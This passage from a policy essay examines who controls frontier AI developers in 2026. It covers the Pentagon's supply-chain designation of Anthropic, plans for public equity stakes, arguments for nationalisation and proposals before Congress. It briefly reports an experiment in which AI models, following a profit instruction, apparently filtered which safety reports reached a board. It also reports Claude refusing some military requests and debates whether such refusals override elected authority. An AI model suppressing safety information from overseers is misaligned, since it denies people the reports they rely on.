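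Premise 2 is about what people who run companies gain or lose by being careful, but the experiment tested AI models responding to a paragraph of text. The models had no shares, customers, competitors or legal duties, so the experiment is not evidence about developers. A model's response to the profit instruction also doesn't show how much commercial pressure its developer faces, since a developer under heavy pressure could train a model that ignores the instruction and a charity could train one that follows it too eagerly. The finding matters to any organisation that lets AI decide which safety reports reach its board. A public laboratory that told its AI to meet a deadline efficiently might have the same problem.

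## 2026: governments, public shareholdings and calls to nationalise

Anthropic's founders can outvote its shareholders, but they also have to deal with the US government, which spent much of 2026 trying to change the company's terms for selling Claude. The dispute is some evidence of what a state wants from frontier AI, and so of what might change if it owned the developers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

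Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it then dropped all but two of its restrictions. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance threatened Americans' privacy.

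On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Governments usually reserve this label for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

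Besides ending a contract, the label required the department's contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in military work. The department also gave itself 180 days to remove all of Anthropic's products. A manufacturer of both fighters and airliners could still use Claude on the airliners, and other federal agencies could still buy it.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflict:

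- One law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that it did not apply to a company that openly enforced the terms of its contract. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.
- The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Judge Henderson dissented, on the ground that honest and open restrictions are not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

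Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the second case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

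### Did a company check the state, or overrule it?

People who fear concentration of control can point to this dispute as a case of a company checking a state. The government wanted AI without limits on two uses that would make a ruler less dependent on other people's cooperation. Anthropic refused and accepted a punishment for it. If the government had owned Anthropic, nobody outside the state could have refused.

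PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) gives the Pentagon's argument that commanders could not be certain Claude would carry out a lawful task when they needed it. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. On this view, Americans elect a president and a Congress, not Anthropic's chief executive, to decide what their army may do. A supplier whose software runs throughout the military could overrule the elected government by refusing at the wrong moment.

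That worry is a good reason to take Claude out of military systems, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using it to check the spelling in a report to the Air Force. A seller can normally decline a sale, and Anthropic did not prevent the Pentagon from doing anything lawful, since the Pentagon could still buy other companies' models. Judge Lin thought the government went further than it needed to because it wanted revenge, but the appeals court's majority concluded that the government had excluded Anthropic for rejecting its contract terms, not for speaking publicly about AI safety.

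Congress could settle the democratic objection either by writing the two limits into law, so that "all lawful uses" would no longer include the uses they prohibit, or by forbidding suppliers to impose such limits. Until it does either, some of the most serious decisions about military AI depend on contract negotiations between a minister and a company.

The episode weakens premise 3, at least for this government. A profit-seeking developer asked for more restraint than the state did, though the state had no shareholders to please. The company gave up little at first, because by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $200 million roughly every day. The ban on contractors threatened much more of its business. Another administration might have demanded stricter limits than the company wanted.

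### Five kinds of public stake

While the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, other officials were talking to AI companies about public stakes in them. The plans under discussion would give the public very different amounts of control.

| Plan | Public share of the profits | Public votes | Could the public body stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suggestion | 5% | 5% at most | No |
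| Passive fund | Depends on the fund's size | None | No |
| Golden share | Little or none | A veto on listed matters | Yes, if releases are on the list |
| Sanders's fund | 50% | Up to half | Only indirectly |
| Nationalisation | Up to 100% | A controlling majority, or direct authority | Yes |

The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), which carries a Financial Times report, says Altman suggested the 5% figure in early talks with the administration. Each leading American developer would give up the same share. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. It was unclear whether Google, Meta or Anthropic would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

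The 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion in July. If the fund paid out 5% of that every year, each American would get about $6 a year. The state would also gain almost no say in how the company is run, because OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors.

OpenAI may gain more than the public does from a government stake in the company. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick describes the stake as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies, and asks how the money would ever reach the public. He also accuses AI investors of a double standard for raging at President Biden's mild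 guidelines but saying little about the stake. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that Altman pitched the idea to the administration as early as the start of 2025, so it cannot be only a response to threats made in 2026.

A golden share gives its holder a veto but not necessarily any profit, which makes it nearly the opposite of OpenAI's plan. The U.S. government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025. In *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, Kim reports proposals for golden shares in AI companies that a government could use when public safety is at risk, and for non-voting public shares.

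### Sanders's 50% fund

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Within 90 days, each company would hand over half its shares to a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his Senate office, puts the total at $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $0.9 trillion at their valuations that spring, so most of the fund would be shares in other companies, many of which do not develop frontier AI.

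Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* reserves one seat for an expert in AI safety and others for labour, privacy, public safety and the management of large funds. The commissioners would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, but the summary does not rank these goals for cases where they conflict.

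Sanders wants the commissioners to use their votes to block harmful decisions. But shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to a company's rules, and do not normally vote on whether to release a model. With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block a proposal but could not elect a director whom all the other shareholders opposed. In June Sanders also promised the public would get seats on company boards, as Fortune (2026) reported, and these would matter more than the votes.

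Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known developers, would be especially hard to control through a public shareholding. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares carry just under 25% of the votes on general matters, because the founders' special share carries 50.1%. The bill would take half of each company's equity in exact proportion, so someone would have to decide who votes that single share once half of it is transferred. OpenAI's foundation also appoints directors through a special class of share. Congress would have to override both arrangements, and in OpenAI's case it would be taking control from a charity.

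Other parts of the bill would be hard to carry out in the time allowed. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI, after which the two parts could not own shares in each other, lend to each other or share directors. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI from its search engine in that time.

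A bigger problem is that the promised payments would be hard to fund. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. It could not sell its shares, so Sanders said the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies generally pay the same dividend on every share of a class. At its May valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would therefore have to pay all its shareholders about $48 billion a year to give the public 5% of the value of its 50% stake. That is nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, before any spending on chips or staff.

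In *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders told the Associated Press that the public could not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. He is right that the government would not have paid for the shares. But if the fund's value halved, so would the payments, and households or hospitals that relied on them would feel the loss.

### Why a share of the profits is a reason to want more profit

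The federal government already takes 21% of company profits in tax, so it has an interest in AI companies' earnings without owning any shares. A shareholding adds to that interest. Suppose a release would earn a company $20 billion before tax, with a 0.4% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $40 billion, so society should refuse. Now suppose that a quarter of the expected harm, $10 billion, would fall on Americans, and that the US government compares that amount with its own income from the release.

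| Government's shareholding | Its income from tax and shares | Its decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.2 billion | Refuse |
| 5% | $5 billion | Refuse |
| 50% | $12.1 billion | Allow |
| 100% | $20 billion | Allow |

The decision changes at a stake of about 37%. A real government would also consider jobs, voters and foreign opinion, but the stake would still push it in the same direction. Voters who received $1,000 a year from AI companies would have a similar motive.

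The US government already earns money from AI chip sales that it restricts for security reasons. Since January 2026 it has approved some sales to China case by case, on condition that it receives a share of the proceeds, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) puts at an estimated 15–20%. Refusing a sale now costs the Treasury revenue, but this does not show that officials have approved an unsafe sale for the money.

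A better argument for Sanders's fund, which he does not make, is that it could reduce racing among American developers. A fund that owned half of each company would gain nothing when one took customers from another. In the 2013 race model, developers take more care when losing matters less to them, and a common owner might instruct its directors to worry less about losing. But a 50% stake could also make the government less willing to slow all the companies down. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds no more than 10% of any public company, as TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* points out, so both effects are much weaker there.

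### The case for taking over the companies

Some people think public shareholdings are far too little. According to the R Street Institute, calls for nationalisation followed the release of ChatGPT and returned in 2026 after Anthropic described its Mythos model as too powerful for immediate public release. In his October article, Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the public cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could cause extinction or committing fraud, because it cannot see inside their laboratories.

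Ackerman's main example is a bill that Anthropic was promoting. Under the draft, regulators would block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission for AI to kill up to 50 people at a time. That is unfair, because a company that killed 49 people would still face lawsuits and possibly prosecution. But he has a point about who set the threshold, because a developer that helps decide when the state may stop it has an interest in setting it high. A state that owned the developer would not need to negotiate a threshold.

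Nationalisation would also solve two problems that Sanders's plan does not. Officials could order a laboratory to stop without first electing directors, and they could inspect its computing records and test results at any time. Outsiders could not see such records and results when OpenAI cut back on safety work.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* comes from the same part of the political spectrum and shares most of these fears, but proposes a different remedy. It argues that limited liability, a privilege granted by the state, makes no sense for harms that nobody can pay for. It calls for licensing, independent testing and legal power to halt an activity in advance, and would have kept Anthropic off the stock market until those laws existed. Neither the article nor Ackerman explains why the state can be trusted more than the companies it would own or license,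 and the Pentagon dispute makes that harder to argue.

### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

In 1946 the US Congress made the federal government the owner of nearly all fissile material and the plants that produced it. In 1954 it allowed companies to own reactors under licence, while the government kept the weapons. The nuclear precedent therefore supports public ownership of bombs, but it also supports letting companies own power stations under a strong regulator.

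The same AI model can do a company's accounts and find flaws in a power grid's software, whereas a bomb has one use and no lawful private customers. Taking over everything that could serve as a weapon would therefore mean taking over most of the frontier AI business. The government could instead own only the models built for dangerous work. Kim reports similar proposals to give public bodies a greater role in managing models for codebreaking, nuclear fusion and defence, along with computing capacity and electricity. But a general model may be better at codebreaking than a specialised one, in which case the more capable codebreaking model could remain in private hands.

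AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Uranium is scarce and hard to enrich, so a government that owns the enrichment plants controls the weapons. Owning an AI developer would give a government less control, because a thief could steal a copy of a model's weights. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and a government can restrict them without owning any developer.

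State ownership kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, but it did not prevent an arms race between states. The analogy with AI should be fairly persuasive to someone who worries mainly about terrorists or reckless executives, but much less so to someone who worries about racing, because a nationalised laboratory would still have foreign rivals.

### One government as owner, customer and regulator

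Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the government cannot be neutral towards AI companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. He compares it to a referee with a stake in the teams. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that, by the institute's count, the administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, mostly without Congress's approval.

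In 2026 the government used its power forcefully against Anthropic without owning a stake in it. In March it used its position as a customer to punish the company, and in June it used export controls to force two of the company's models offline. The government owned no stake in Nvidia either, but CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in restoring the chief executive, Jensen Huang, after the board dismissed him over alleged misconduct. Trump later said it was probably not too late for the government to take a stake in Nvidia.

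Ownership would give officials a reason to use these powers selectively. If the government owned half of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, a ban on Claude would raise the value of its shares. Equal stakes in every developer, as in both Altman's and Sanders's plans, would avoid that conflict but would still tempt officials to be lenient with the whole industry. Regulators already tend to be a little more lenient with public bodies than with private ones.

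An independent commission might keep the owner separate from the regulator. Its independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss its members, and in 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission, despite laws meant to protect them.

### Would rivals abroad gain?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes every form of public stake. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft" nationalisation, and argues that both replace competition with political choices about which firms, methods and uses deserve support. He says that markets show what works by letting many firms try, and that governments that controlled earlier communications technologies damaged innovation, free speech and national competitiveness. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

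Thierer's argument about discovery is strong for ordinary products but less persuasive for frontier AI, where supporters of nationalisation want fewer developers experimenting because they think an experiment could kill people. It also barely applies to OpenAI's 5% plan, under which officials would not choose anything.

Politicians worry most about foreign competition. By July 2026 officials were concerned about Chinese open models that were nearly as capable as some leading American ones and much cheaper. A nationalised laboratory might lose staff who wanted equity, and foreign businesses might not want to depend on a model that the US government could switch off. Those businesses had some reason for concern, because on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship,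 so it blocked everybody, and the government did not clear it to restore access until 30 June.

Two and a half weeks is too short a time to show whether customers would leave for good. The objection also applies to any policy that slows American companies, including strict licensing, so it does not specifically favour private ownership. Both sides of the Pentagon dispute use it. The department says it cannot fight with a model that might refuse. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

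### The accord, the Force and the new Congress

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The Associated Press reported that they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might uncover the hidden cutbacks that outsiders missed at OpenAI, but the companies can ignore what the auditor finds. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. The appointment gave the government someone to deal with the companies but did not transfer any shares or votes.

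Altman has proposed something more ambitious, a US-led international forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. TAG24's *OpenAI considers US government ownership stake in bid to improve ties* quotes him as writing that the forum could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". Altman, who runs a profit-seeking developer, is stating premise 2 here, though his proposal would leave developers in private hands.

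Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and take over in January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that relays Reuters reports, lists several proposals:

- Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models, and rules on when AI companies are liable for harm.
- Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in court.
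- The AI Kill Switch Act, from one Democrat and one Republican in the House, would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow, suspend or shut down AI products.
- Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause.

These were still proposals in early December, when *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) described the Democrats' plans for the coming year. None of those plans would make the state an owner. Sanders's bill had almost no chance in the old Congress, and his Democratic allies' main proposals for the new one concern testing, liability and the power to stop a model.

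David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until March, expects that a federal department will approve every frontier model and use that power to censor their output. A law could reduce this danger by listing the grounds for blocking a model and letting judges review each decision, as the senators intend. The June order had neither safeguard in practice, if Anthropic's account is right. The company says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. Sacks defended the administration the next day.

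### How much control has moved

The accord, the Force and the talks about shareholdings have left companies in charge of what they build and when they release it. The June order did shift control to the state, which barred foreign nationals from two of the world's most advanced models without owning a share. To comply, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone for 18 days. The appeals court's September ruling gave the state more power over how the military uses AI, because an official who dislikes a supplier's openly stated restrictions can now treat them as a security risk. But the ruling favoured fewer restrictions, so it did nothing for people who want companies replaced for the sake of safety.

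A power to block releases would permanently shift much more control. It would still not cover accidents during testing and training, such as the attack on Hugging Face. El-Sayed's proposed agency could inspect a laboratory and order a pause before a model reached the public. Creating the agency would require Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress.
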